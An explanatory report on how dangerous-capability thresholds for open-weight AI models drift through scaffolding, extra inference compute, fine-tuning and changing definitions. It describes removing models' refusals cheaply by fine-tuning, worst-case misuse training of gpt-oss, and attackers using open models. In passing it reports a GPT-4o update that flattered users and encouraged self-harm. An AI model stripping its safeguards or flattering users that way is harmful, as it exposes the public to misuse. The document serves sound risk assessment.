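# How dangerous-capability lines move for openly released AI models

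## What a dangerous-capability line is and what can move

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has about 117 billion of them. The developer of a closed-weight, or hosted, model keeps the weights private, runs the model on servers it controls and lets customers use it through a website or a programming interface.

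Publishing a model's weights lets an organisation run the model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own tasks, and rely on a version that nobody else can change or retire. Some safety research also needs direct access to the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists these benefits alongside a warning that release creates a lasting risk of misuse if the model has dangerous abilities.

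Developers who publish weights usually answer that warning by stating that the model falls below some level of dangerous ability, called a capability line or threshold. The statement can be true at release and false a year later, because the model, the test, the comparison and the wording of the line can all change. Drift is any such change that alters which models count as below a line, or whether a released model still does.

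### From a severe harm to a release decision

Developers publish their capability lines in policies called safety frameworks, along with their tests and the safeguards they require. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, counts twelve companies with such a policy as of December 2025, nine of which had set capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that covers thresholds. Frameworks usually have an "if-then" structure, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. If a model reaches a stated ability, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. A company can adopt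 such a rule before any model has that ability.

OpenAI's line for biology starts from "severe harm", the only kind its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers. The framework defines this as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology, the feared route to such harm is an attack with a known agent by a group outside any government, with a model supplying expertise the group lacks. The group would also need laboratories and sensitive materials, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that access to these is still a barrier, though not an absolute one.

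OpenAI derives a threshold in words, called "High", from that route. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novices" meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The help must also be counterfactual, meaning that it goes beyond what the same person could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

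Other companies draw the line in slightly different places. Anthropic's policy, as reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, refers to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and covers deploying a weapon as well as making or obtaining one. Microsoft's framework has four levels. A model counts as high risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with that kind of education, and reaches the top level if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. Two companies could therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree on whether it crosses the line.

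Developers use indicator tests as measurable proxies for "meaningful help to novices", because measuring that help directly would mean having novices build a weapon. OpenAI sets a threshold score in advance for each automated test and treats a higher result as a sign that the model may have crossed the line.

One of these tests is TroubleshootingBench, described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online. For each procedure they wrote three questions describing a mistake and the failed result, and the model has to identify and correct the mistake. Twelve other experts also took the test, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at their 80th percentile score, 36.4%. Because only twelve people took it, that figure depends on the results of a couple of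 them. Every model OpenAI tested scored below the threshold, including gpt-oss-120b and the stronger hosted model o3.

Results on the other biology tests were mixed. The models scored below the median expert (42%) on 108 questions about errors in published procedures, but above the human average (40%) on virology troubleshooting. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people pick up only by doing the work, all of them beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. If OpenAI had applied its 80th-percentile rule to this test, every model would have exceeded the threshold.

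Someone has to decide what the test scores mean taken together. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI describes the determination as a holistic judgement on all the available evidence. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. For gpt-oss-120b, the group also reviewed versions that OpenAI had deliberately trained for misuse. It concluded that even these did not reach High, and OpenAI released the weights.

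Each step in this chain substitutes something easier to assess. The framework uses help for novices as a proxy for a mass-casualty attack, and the tests use written answers about failed experiments as a proxy for that help. A model could do well on the written tests and still be of little use to a beginner who cannot handle the equipment. It could also do badly because the testers did not bring out its full ability.

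That second possibility makes elicitation important. Elicitation is testers' attempt to draw out the most a model can do. It includes switching off refusals and giving the model a good scaffold, which is software around the model that supplies tools, memory, planning steps or several cooperating copies. OpenAI aims to test with the best scaffolds available at the time, and to train the model further as part of the tests if it plans to release the weights. Even so, it regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may later do.

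The High line in biology is absolute. It depends on the harm a model could enable, and its baseline, the tools of 2021, stays the same whatever other companies release. A relative line depends on a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with models that are already available. The Frontier Model Forum sees a drawback in each approach. A fixed baseline may put a careful developer at a disadvantage to less strict rivals, while a moving one may allow "risk creep", a gradual rise in the danger that everyone accepts.

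### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare this case with OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI could remove its own copy of that model and publish a better one, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. Ending downloads still helps by slowing the spread, as the UK AI Security Institute points out in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

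Most of the safeguards on a hosted model also don't carry over when a developer releases the weights. The company that runs a hosted model can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns of use, ask customers who they are, and close accounts, but it does all of this on its own servers, outside the weights. A developer can publish a filter with an open-weight model, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter out.

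Refusals do remain in a model after its weights are released, because the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, but they are easy to remove. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that further training brought gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while its general abilities held up. Leaving hazardous material out of the original training data is probably more durable, because a user then has to teach the model something it never learned, but Casper and colleagues report mixed results for this method too.

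Crossing a capability line triggers extra protection for a hosted model, but the developer can still release it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the three hosted models in its July 2026 family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI released them with matching safeguards. OpenAI's framework offers three kinds of argument that a model over the line is safe from malicious users: the model refuses robustly, monitors catch misuse in time, or only trusted people have access. Publishing the weights undoes all three. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has little to rely on except the judgement that the model is below the line, and it cannot add protection later if that judgement is wrong.

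The time available for such judgements is also shrinking. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

### Four kinds of drift

An invented example helps distinguish the possible changes. Suppose a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, on a scale where a higher score means more danger. The developer has set its line at 60, and the model scores 40, so the developer publishes the weights.

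The model can become more capable. A year after release, users have trained it further on specialised data and connected it to a scaffold that did not exist when the developer tested it. The developer's original finding was correct and the line is still at 60, but the modified model now scores 65 on the same test.

The measurement can improve without any change to the model. Suppose a second team gives the original file more attempts at each question and lets it use tools that were available all along, and it scores 63. The model was then already over the line when it was released. The elicitation gap, the difference between what a test measured and what the same model could do with better elicitation, was 23 points. Better measurement can also lower a score, for instance if the first test used questions whose answers were in the training data.

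From the outside these two changes look alike, since both turn a 40 into something above 60. More effort before release would have uncovered the 63. The scaffold behind the 65, and the data behind that scaffold, did not exist yet, so no amount of testing could have uncovered it. A developer can only allow for such gains by forecasting them. Many real cases mix the two, and it is often hard to tell how much of an improvement was there from the start.

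A competitor can move a relative line by releasing a model of its own. Suppose the developer set its line at 60 because the best open-weight model already available, its reference model, scored 50, and the developer was willing to go 10 points higher. If a competitor then publishes an open-weight model that scores 70, the same rule puts the line at 80. The developer's released model, which scores 40, is no less dangerous than before, but it is now 40 points below the line instead of 20. The larger effect is on the developer's next model, because a model that scores 75 would be blocked under the old line but allowed under the new one. A line that follows the best open-weight model will tend to go up and stay up because nobody can recall published weights, while a line that follows hosted models can come down again when a company withdraws one.

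Finally, the developer can rewrite the definition. It might raise the line from 60 to 80, replace the test, narrow the group of people whose misuse counts, or drop the category. Some rewriting is reasonable, since a test can turn out to track the harm badly. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its own framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). A stricter definition is a problem for open weights because if the developer lowers the line to 35, the model that scored 40 is now above it, and all its copies are still in circulation.

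Several of these changes can happen to the same model at once, and a rise in the line can then hide a rise in ability. Suppose the first test scored the model 10 points too low, so its true score at release was 50, and new tools later add 15 points, bringing it to 65. If the line has meanwhile risen to 80, the developer can say at every point that the model is below the line, even though it has passed the level the developer first considered too dangerous to release.

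## Gains from tools, scaffolds and more computation at use

A model's weights need a program to run them. The program supplies text, and the model extends it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can change that program. With a different program, the model may complete tasks it failed in the developer's tests, even though its weights are unchanged.

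### How unchanged weights can do more

Prompting is the easiest change to make. A user can put a few solved examples before a question, or ask the model to work through the problem in steps before it answers. Working in steps helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps adds computation, and every later token can draw on those steps. Developers now train many models to reason this way without being asked, and users can often choose how long the reasoning may run.

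Tools handle tasks that a model does badly on its own. The model writes a request, such as a sum for a calculator or a command for a computer, in an agreed format. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. A scaffold repeats this loop many times. It may also replace the older part of a long record with a summary, so the model can keep working when the full record is more text than it can take in at once.

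Users can also run the model several times and keep the best answer. Its answers to the same question vary because the software picks each token partly at random. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 5% success rate, ten attempts would give about a 40% chance of at least one success. Real gains are often smaller than the formula suggests, because a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. This is easy for computer code, which a program can run and check, but hard for medical advice.

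### Compute-equivalent gain

These techniques are hard to compare because they improve scores on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute, the total calculation used in training, to match a technique's improvement.

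The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is how many times more training compute a model would need to score equally well without it. If P(C) is the score of a model trained with compute C, and E(C) is that model's score with the enhancement, then the gain is C′/C, where P(C′) = E(C). The definition assumes that the developer spends the compute as efficiently as possible in both cases. The gain also depends on the model family and the test, so a gain of 5 in arithmetic doesn't make a model as good at everything as one trained with five times the compute.

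Toolformer's developers trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics and on questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests, learning to use tools improved Toolformer's results by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

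They sorted the enhancements they reviewed into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training compute | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of question | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
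| Scaffolding | An agent that searches among plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | A small model trained on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

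Most of the enhancements in the review improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning, where needed, typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A group without the money to train a leading model could therefore still improve one.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments for their review. They took their figures from other researchers' papers, often had to settle for lower bounds, and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The figures also describe models from 2023 and earlier. Many current models reason in steps and use tools from the start, so a developer's release tests may already include some of these gains. Two of the five types can also change the model's weights. Better training data always does, and tool use sometimes does, as with Toolformer, which needed fine-tuning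 before it could use its tools.

A compute-equivalent gain can be expressed as time. If the compute behind leading models grows by a factor of g each year, a gain of G is worth 12 × ln(G) / ln(g) months of that growth. A fivefold gain is worth about 14 months if g is 4, about 18 months if g is 3, and exactly 12 months if g is 5. Developers would probably reach the same score sooner, because the formula leaves out improvements in training methods.

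Two enhancements that each give a fivefold gain in effective compute give a 25-fold gain together only if the second multiplies effective compute by as much after the first as it would alone. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, and either a calculator or step-by-step reasoning raises its score to 55, which an unaided model would need five times the compute to reach. If both correct the same 15 arithmetic mistakes, using them together still gives 55, and the combined gain is still fivefold. If they correct different mistakes, the score rises to 70, and the combined gain depends on how much compute an unaided model would need to reach 70, which could be more or less than 25 times the original.

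Some enhancements do reinforce each other. In the 2023 review, training on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain equivalent to a factor of more than 67 on mathematics tests. Adding a majority vote among many answers raised that factor above 2,000 on two of the tests. Davidson and colleagues left open how much all the known enhancements would improve performance together.

### Same weights, different scaffolds

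More recently, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured some of these effects directly for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It used SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software, to compare the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold built outside the institute. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, new models in a minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent.

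The two lines had started to converge by AISI's latest tests, which covered models released up to October 2025. AISI could not tell why. Scaffolds may matter less for newer models, the test may have become too easy to show a difference, or scaffold developers may need time to catch up with each new model.

Large differences between scaffolds remain, however. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results for several models on a smaller version of SWE-bench, with each model run in a scaffold made for software repair and in one made for general use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in the specialised scaffold and 34% in the general one. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12% respectively. These gaps may be due as much to the weakness of the general scaffold as to the strength of the specialised one.

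A simpler scaffold can work better than a more complicated one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles results in which GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of software problems depending on the scaffold, and a scaffold's complexity did not predict how well it did. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* includes a case in which cutting the number of tools from 15 to 2 raised the success rate from 80% to 100%. A useful improvement to an open-weight model may therefore take little engineering, which makes it harder for the developer to predict who will find it.

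A newer model can matter more than a clever scaffold. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) compares systems for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. A plain agent running GPT-5.5 beat the 91% that a purpose-built system had scored with the older Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the rise in record scores on a benchmark usually comes from newer models, so the rise doesn't show how much more copies of an older model can do.

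*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) covers three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. With the scaffold, programming language and length of run held constant, a model that tested its work after its last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. This is a correlation, and models may test more when they are already close to a solution, but it suggests that a scaffold could help by requiring a test after the last edit. Letting the model run for longer would not have been enough, since the typical failed run was already 1.6 to 2 times as long as the typical successful one.

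### Same weights, more computation

Researchers often measure hacking ability with "capture-the-flag" exercises. The model has to solve a security puzzle in an isolated computer system and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text. These exercises suit experiments on how much computation a model uses, because success is unmistakable and the model can keep trying until it succeeds.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an attacker could cheaply improve an open-weight model. With up to 20 rounds of interaction per exercise, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder solved 58% of the exercises in a single attempt. They then tried five kinds of improvement on a budget of eight hours on one high-end processor, which cost less than $36. Four of the five did not change the model's weights: more attempts, more rounds within an attempt, revising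 the prompt after a failure, and redesigning the agent's workflow.

Performance rose from 58% to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Revising the prompt worked best. The test set was small and fairly easy, with 36 exercises from a high-school competition, so each counts for almost three percentage points.

The gains shrank with each increase. Wei and colleagues tested up to ten attempts and 30 rounds, and found that the model often got stuck repeating the same command. They also warn that repeated attempts require a target that the attacker can reset or copy. A real system may lock an account after several failures, which leaves the attacker with one good try.

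Their fifth method, training the model on its own successful attempts, also shows why gains don't simply multiply. Longer training improved the model's results on a single attempt at the practice exercises, but its answers became more alike. Extra attempts then added less, and with many attempts the longer-trained version scored lower.

A newer open-weight model had more room to improve. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran DeepSeek v4 Flash three times on each of 39 professional-level exercises from the Cybench benchmark. They allowed up to $2.10 of computation per run, then calculated the success rate for a $0.80 limit by counting every run that had cost more than that as a failure. The success rate was 76.1% with the $0.80 limit and 86.3% with the $2.10 limit. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 17 percentage points.

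Most models in that study stopped improving after about 50 tool uses, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new exercises after 800. It averaged about 145 tool uses per run, while the hosted GPT-5.5 averaged 21. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the exercises and gained only 2.6 points from the higher limit. A weaker model can thus make up some of the difference by working longer, as long as each step is cheap.

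The same study also tested defence by having the model investigate records of a past attack. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. According to Kassianik and colleagues, the extra money often paid for more searches after the model had already missed the crucial clue. The defensive task used only one public set of records, so the difference between attack and defence may not hold generally.

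Extra attempts also do little for a model that can hardly do the task. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), the open-weight Qwen3-14B solved 2.0% of a harder set of hacking exercises with one attempt and 3.0% with two. If the attempts had been independent and the exercises equally difficult, it would have solved almost 4% with two.

The widest comparison covers hosted models only. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave up to 12 models far more tokens than usual on seven benchmarks, using simple scaffolds. The benefit varied a great deal by subject:

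- On two software benchmarks, where testers already allow millions of tokens, going beyond the usual limit added 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points.
- On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points.
- On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points, although the sample had only twelve problems.
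- On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also added about 12 points.

On 71 of AISI's own hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens.

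The scoring was generous because a model could submit many answers and received credit if any of them was right, and in half of the main experiment and all the hacking exercises it also learned whether each answer was correct. An attacker often gets this feedback in practice, since it is usually obvious when a break-in has worked, but someone using a model to answer a chemistry question would not.

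McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with the short runs. Long reasoning and repeated attempts draw on the same token budget, which is another reason not to multiply their separate gains.

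AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect on hacking exercises as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For one recent model, raising the limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The institute had earlier estimated that the horizon of the leading models doubles every 4.7 months when every model gets 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, new models would take roughly a year to produce the same sixfold increase, which is about 2.6 doublings.

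That measurement comes from a hosted model, and an open-weight model might gain less. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. If the same is true of open-weight models, tests with a small budget will miss more ability with each new release.

A developer could have tested with 50 million tokens before release, so the higher score is a better measurement rather than a new ability. But the price of those tokens can change after release, and AISI points out that cheaper computation puts abilities that were once too expensive to use within reach of more people. No model completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An attacker who can't afford such a run at release may be able to afford it two years later, using the same weights and scaffold.

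### Whether higher scores mean more harm

Even if these measurements are accurate, they may not matter outside the laboratory. A capture-the-flag exercise always has a solution, nobody is defending the system, and the attacker faces no consequences for failing. Real attackers already have good tools and may gain little from a model that is better at these exercises.

Recent evidence from the UK answers part of this objection. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used scaffolds that security professionals had built for authorised testing. The NCSC blamed the wide availability of these scaffolds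 "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

The NCSC described advantages similar to those in the experiments. Compared with people working without them, the automated systems were faster, searched exhaustively, learned from failures at once and cost little to run at scale. Kassianik and colleagues' results suggest that open-weight models might appeal to attackers partly because they refuse less often. In their hacking exercises, two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, initially refused all 117 runs and 106 of 117 runs respectively, while the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none.

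The NCSC's account does not show that the attacks had become more sophisticated. The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave attackers only what a typical attacker could already get, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that this could change. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency likewise expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

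The account also does not separate the possible causes. The NCSC mentions open models and resold access to hosted ones together, and better scaffolds and better models arrived in the same period, so nobody can attribute the whole rise to released weights. The evidence is also very recent. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that software companies were finding far more weaknesses than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation.

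The objection that gains on benchmarks have no effect on real attacks is therefore hard to maintain. A weaker version still holds, because although many cheap attacks on familiar weaknesses do real damage, the NCSC reported nothing on the scale of the "severe harm" that OpenAI's framework covers.

The results on hacking are also a poor guide to biology. AISI found the largest gains where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes, and suggests that gains may be smaller where feedback is slow, unreliable or missing. A laboratory experiment can take days and fail for reasons the model cannot observe. Tools do help with some computer work. In tests for AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models given web search and specialised software completed parts of a biological design task but struggled to finish it.

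On medical questions, the gain from extra computation depends largely on being able to pick out a good answer. A larger token limit hardly improved the models' scores on HealthBench, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget among ten separate attempts, the chance that at least one answer reached their pass mark rose from 50% to 78%. They could identify that answer using doctors' marking criteria, but a novice choosing among ten plausible sets of laboratory instructions would have no such criteria.

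## Further training of released weights

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can change its weights. Fine-tuning is a short round of further training that starts from the published weights, so whoever does it pays only for the added training. It can remove refusals, which exposes abilities the model already has, or add abilities the model lacked.

Before release, a developer can measure the abilities that a model's refusals hide by testing a copy trained not to refuse. The abilities that outsiders could add through further training are harder to bound, because they depend on the outsiders' data, methods and money.

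It can be hard to tell whether further training exposes an ability the model already had or adds a new one. A language model gives almost every possible answer some probability, however small, so in a strict sense it can already produce almost anything. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore count an ability as present only if the model can produce it within a realistic budget of attempts and computation. By that standard, the type of training doesn't determine whether an ability was added. Training on worked examples can add ability if the examples come from a stronger model, while training with rewards may only make rare correct answers more common.

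### What removing refusals exposes

Removing a model's refusals is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 in computing. Casper and colleagues note that even if a model resists thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Many users need no training skills, because others have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

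*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much dangerous ability refusals had concealed in two families of models. These were Meta's Llama-3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. For each model, the researchers measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answered. They multiplied the two figures to estimate the model's "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is how much this estimate changes when someone removes the safeguards.

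In biology, the original Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified ones answered up to 95%. Modification hardly changed accuracy, so Meta's safety training had suppressed answers without removing the underlying knowledge. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If both answered 95% of requests after modification, multiplying accuracy by the share of requests answered would give 0.52 for the small model and 0.81 for the large one. For most of the original models, this product was below 0.05 regardless of size. The safety gap between original and modified models therefore widens as models grow, and a developer who tests only the version with its refusals intact will not see it.

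The product is a rough measure, because random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions and a model that picks the right option may still be unable to write usable instructions. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. The larger models lost less, and another method of removing refusals caused no such loss. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only two model families, both with ordinary safeguards.

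A large safety gap also requires a model that already has dangerous abilities. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that when versions of the company's open-weight Inkling models were trained to comply with harmful requests, they gave no new help on weapons or hacking tasks.

### How training with rewards works

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is the main method for doing more than removing a model's refusals. The model attempts a task several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, and repeats this over many tasks. This method doesn't require anyone to write out solutions, unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked examples.

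The method needs tasks with a reliable automatic check. Hacking exercises and biology exam questions have one, but a laboratory procedure does not, because someone would have to carry it out.

The model also has to succeed at the tasks some of the time. If every attempt at a task fails, they all earn the same reward and the software has nothing to reinforce. With a success rate of one in a thousand and eight attempts per task, fewer than 1% of tasks would produce even one success. Trainers can start with easier tasks or worked examples, but that takes expertise, as does writing a check that the model can't pass by cheating.

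Many versions of the method also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Li and Liu set out what the best possible result then looks like:

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Here p(y) is the probability of an answer y before training, q(y) is its probability after training, R(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. If a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has a reward of 0, and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. A correct answer that the model gave 1% of the time now appears about 60% of the time. One that started at one in a million rises only to about 0.015%, which is still too rare to be useful. Training with a weaker penalty, or training that lets the model explore with tools, can raise these probabilities more.

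### Whether rewards add ability or only reliability

Researchers test whether training has added new abilities by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves everything the trained model does, the training has mostly improved reliability. This is often the result on mathematics problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reward training raised the single-attempt score of the open-weight Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points. However, the model's answers became less varied, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

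Tasks that involve tools and several dependent steps may be different. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 of 100 test questions and the trained one solved 81. On mathematics, which the training did not cover, both solved 84. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions lowered the score on the search questions to 73.

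The gain is small. The trained model solved five questions that the original did not and failed one that the original solved, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Sixty-four attempts are also too few to show that a question is out of reach, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would still fail all 64 about half the time. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger shift on search tasks, where the open-weight GLM 4.5 Air did better with two attempts after training than with sixteen before it, but that comparison used even fewer attempts.

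*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the model already is to being able to do the task. It makes the model more reliable on tasks it can already do and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. The survey also cites evidence that learning from a stronger model widens the range of problems a model can solve.

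Whether rewards teach a model new abilities or mainly make it more reliable matters less for a capability line than for testing. An attacker who gets one try at a live system benefits a great deal from a model that succeeds 60% of the time instead of 1%, whether or not that counts as a new ability. But if rewards mainly improve reliability, a developer can estimate much of the possible gain before release by giving the model many attempts at each task, without doing the training.

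### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

As part of its decision to release gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a nearly finished version of the model for misuse. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model as this attacker might, using OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement-learning methods. They did not expect dramatic changes, because the model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

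In biology, researchers trained the released model to search the web as it reasoned, using a mixture of public, internal and AI-generated material. They also trained it not to refuse. Scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the further-trained model passed the expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built extra training data for that skill.

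Wallace and colleagues compared the trained model with a version of OpenAI's hosted o3 that did not refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
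| Written questions on creating a threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Clearly higher |

On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the trained model scored on average about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, but it was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a result close to o3's was probably only modestly below the threshold.

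The cybersecurity training had much less effect. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from high-school, university and uncategorised sets, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The trained model scored slightly higher on those, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3 on any cybersecurity test. The team also used five "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to chain together several steps of an attack. They rated four of the five as easy and expected a security professional to be able to solve them all. Without hints, every model scored 0% on the ranges.

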